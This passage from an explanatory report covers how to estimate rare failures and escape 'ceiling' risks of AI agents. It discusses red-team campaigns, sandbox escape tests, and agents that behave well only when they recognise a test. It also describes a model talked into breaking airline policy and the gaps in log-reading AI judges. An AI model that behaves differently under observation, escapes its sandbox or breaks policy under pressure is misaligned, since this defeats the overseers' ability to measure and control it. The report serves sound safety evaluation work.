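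Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed benchmark. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match this. A high attack success rate alone doesn't make a test informative. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

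These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Kaur suggests measuring the first with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Developers often build such models, Kaur says, but almost never report the results. In a sandbox test, the positive control would be a copy of the sandbox with a known flaw. If the testers can't find that flaw, their failure to escape from the real sandbox is poor evidence that it is secure.

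The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the harm rates are assumptions. More seriously, a clean result applies only to inputs like the ones tested. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark to 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

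### Estimating rare events from few runs

According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), evaluators in practice measure rare failures by running the model many times and counting the failures. This becomes impractical when a single agent run takes hours. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate an agent's chance of success on tasks it had never completed.

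In expert best-of-N, the system samples several possible next steps each time the agent acts and ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert picks the first one that makes progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the agent has received. This help is measured in bits, and each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone.

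Even the top step on the list adds one bit, which halves the estimate, so an agent that always completes an easy ten-step task would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. A critique published the same year pointed out that adding trivial steps can give an easy task the same score as a hard one. It also compared the estimates with measured success rates on ten small tasks and found almost no relationship. The agent solved one task 30% of the time, but the estimate was 5%. It solved another 20% of the time, but the estimate was near zero. Errors in this direction are the dangerous kind because they make an agent look less capable than it is.

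The critique proposed having the expert count the share of sampled steps that make progress. This gave better estimates for the same two tasks, 30% and 8%, though the second was still too low. It advised basing critical decisions only on runs of the whole task.

Another of DeepMind's methods splits a task into milestones, starts the agent at each one, and multiplies the success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a case in which two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given a limit of about 9%, so most of the apparent precision comes from the multiplication.

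*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives three reasons to doubt the milestone method, which multiplies milestone results to estimate success on the whole task: the prepared starting states may differ from those an agent reaches by itself, the milestones may not be the only route, and the attempts may share a hidden cause. The paper reports evidence of the second problem. When any correct final answer counted as a success, the true rate fell outside the method's interval on seven of the ten tasks. Multiplying milestone results therefore doesn't give a safe upper limit for the whole task.

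Later methods estimate probabilities from the model's own outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a test can miss when it collects only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to small open models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most likely response, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

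To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal values to make an unsafe version of it. They sample k answers x₁ to xₖ from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if a judge model considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 200 of 500 answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The original model's estimated rate is then (200/500)/1,000, or 0.04%. This technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

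If the unsafe version rarely produces some of the failures that the original model would, the estimate may become unstable or collapse, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). For the coding agent, testers would learn almost nothing about failures involving the build from an unsafe version that always attacked the package proxy. The method also needs the model's weights and a reliable judge, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers. Agents take many steps, and the corrections multiply from step to step, so the estimates would probably become much less stable.

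In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest probability that any one of many queries will produce a given behaviour. They measure this probability for each test query, transform the results so that the highest values should fall roughly on a straight line, and extend a line fitted to the top ten. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

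This is useful when a product will receive many more queries of the same kind. It doesn't cover an attacker who adapts, because Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Angell and colleagues show that changing only the wording of queries can greatly change the risk. They had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The smaller figure is far too low to confirm by ordinary sampling, but the increase would be very large even if the true starting rate were much higher.

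*SCARCE* (2026) accounts for attackers by assuming that some fraction of users are adversarial. A company would have to guess that fraction, and one skilled attacker may matter more than a thousand careless ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". For now, these methods seem better suited to estimating a low typical rate than to finding an agent's ceiling.

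### Agents that recognise a test

Test recognition can give test runs a shared cause, which invalidates calculations that treat the runs as independent. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a thousand clean runs may all reflect the same response to the same cues. Kaur notes that combining several sources of evidence helps little when a single strategy determines all of their results.

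In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) compare agents that change their behaviour when they recognise a test with malware that stays harmless in an analyst's sandbox and attacks only on a real victim's machine. They don't claim that agents are malicious. A model could behave differently under test because of its training or instructions, without any lasting goal. The paper is a position piece with no new measurements, so it can't show how common this is. Even so, test recognition was one of Apollo Research's reasons for giving little weight to GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour.

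Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the harness and reporting the worst result. They also suggest repeating tests at unpredictable times after release and doing "shadow" runs, in which the agent works with realistic interfaces but the software doesn't carry out irreversible actions. The worst result suits a ceiling test better than an average. But the worst of several noisy rates tends to be too high by chance, so testers should repeat the test on that harness version before quoting its rate.

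A confirmed crossing is still valid evidence if the agent recognised the test, because the agent got through either way. Recognition also can't affect an assume-breach test run without the agent. A company that suspects its agent recognises tests can rely more on what the surrounding system prevents.

### Reading the logs as well as the scores

A score alone can't show whether the agent tried to cross the boundary and failed, never tried, or stopped because a tool broke. Suppose a company reports 300 runs without a crossing, but the logs show that the agent's tools failed at the start of 120 of them. Only the other 180 runs tested the boundary, so the upper limit on the rate of crossings rises from about 1% to about 1.7%. Testers should decide before testing which failures disqualify a run, so that they can't discard inconvenient results later.

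In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give three reasons to read logs. Scores can misstate an agent's capability, fail to predict how useful it will be in practice, and hide dangerous actions on the way to a correct answer. Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated customers under an airline's policies. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Once they removed those tasks, the average rate at which 13 models succeeded five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

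GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but in the logs, simulated customers who pushed for an exception were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy. Although this comparison used only 13 tasks, security teams need this kind of result because it shows how agents respond to pressure.

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to define what they are looking for, make sure the log includes everything relevant, check automated labels against human ones, and measure how the labels relate to outcomes. For rare and serious events, such as a deleted database, they prioritize not missing any, since a person can easily check a few false alarms. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also uses logs to confirm that a hacking evaluation worked as intended.

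One objection is that long logs need AI judges, which brings back many of the problems the logs were meant to solve. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting as an agent for thousands of steps. That is reasonable, but GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes in the Hugging Face review show that a strong model can still draw wrong conclusions from long logs. A person can check every crossing the judge reports but not the ones it overlooks, so testers should treat a count from an automated search as a minimum. Some agent transcripts from 2026 proved unreliable, so testers should also confirm crossings using records that the agent could not alter.

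### What a report must state

A reader can't weigh a result without knowing how it was produced. Kaur reviewed nine documents that developers published about models from GPT-4 to Claude 4, and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both events and trials. That rate was for Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave a response judged harmful for 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so the figures don't show what share of responses were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

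The table below lists the minimum for a ceiling test, with an invented example for the coding agent.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, harness, tools, credentials, safeguards and network rules | Production version with safeguards on; reads public tickets and writes branches |
| Budget | Number of independent trials, what counts as one, and the tokens, time and money spent | 300 runs in 12 scenarios, with 5 million tokens per run, and 5 separate attack campaigns |
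| Attackers | Their skill, what they knew and what they learned after each failure | Two security engineers with a network map, who saw the full log after each attempt |
| Boundaries tried | Each boundary, how testers attacked it and whether they assumed any part had already failed | Package proxy and build server, with the proxy treated as compromised in 50 runs |
| Crossings | Number of events and trials, the evidence for each and the result of any repeats | Canary deployment token used in 4 runs, and in 5 of 5 repeats |
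| Untested routes | Every mapped route that nobody tried, and known gaps in the map | Name server, stored notes from earlier sessions, takeover of the repository server |

The company could say from these results that the agent can obtain the deployment token, and that its testers found no way out through the proxy within the stated budget. Nobody tested the name server, so the company could not claim that the agent is unable to reach the internet. If it quotes a rate, it should include an interval that accounts for the number of scenarios, which was 12.

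Kaur recommends that evaluators register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision rules before the test, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. For a ceiling test, the registered plan should include the events that will count as crossings. Evaluators should still report a crossing the plan didn't anticipate, and mark it as unanticipated.

Publishing a list of untested routes might help an attacker, so a company can give the details in confidence to its customers, an outside evaluator or a regulator and publish only the general kinds of route. Kirgis and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for logs, with redaction for the public and controlled access for independent evaluators. If the company adds a tool or widens a credential's access, the new routes go on the untested list until somebody tests them.
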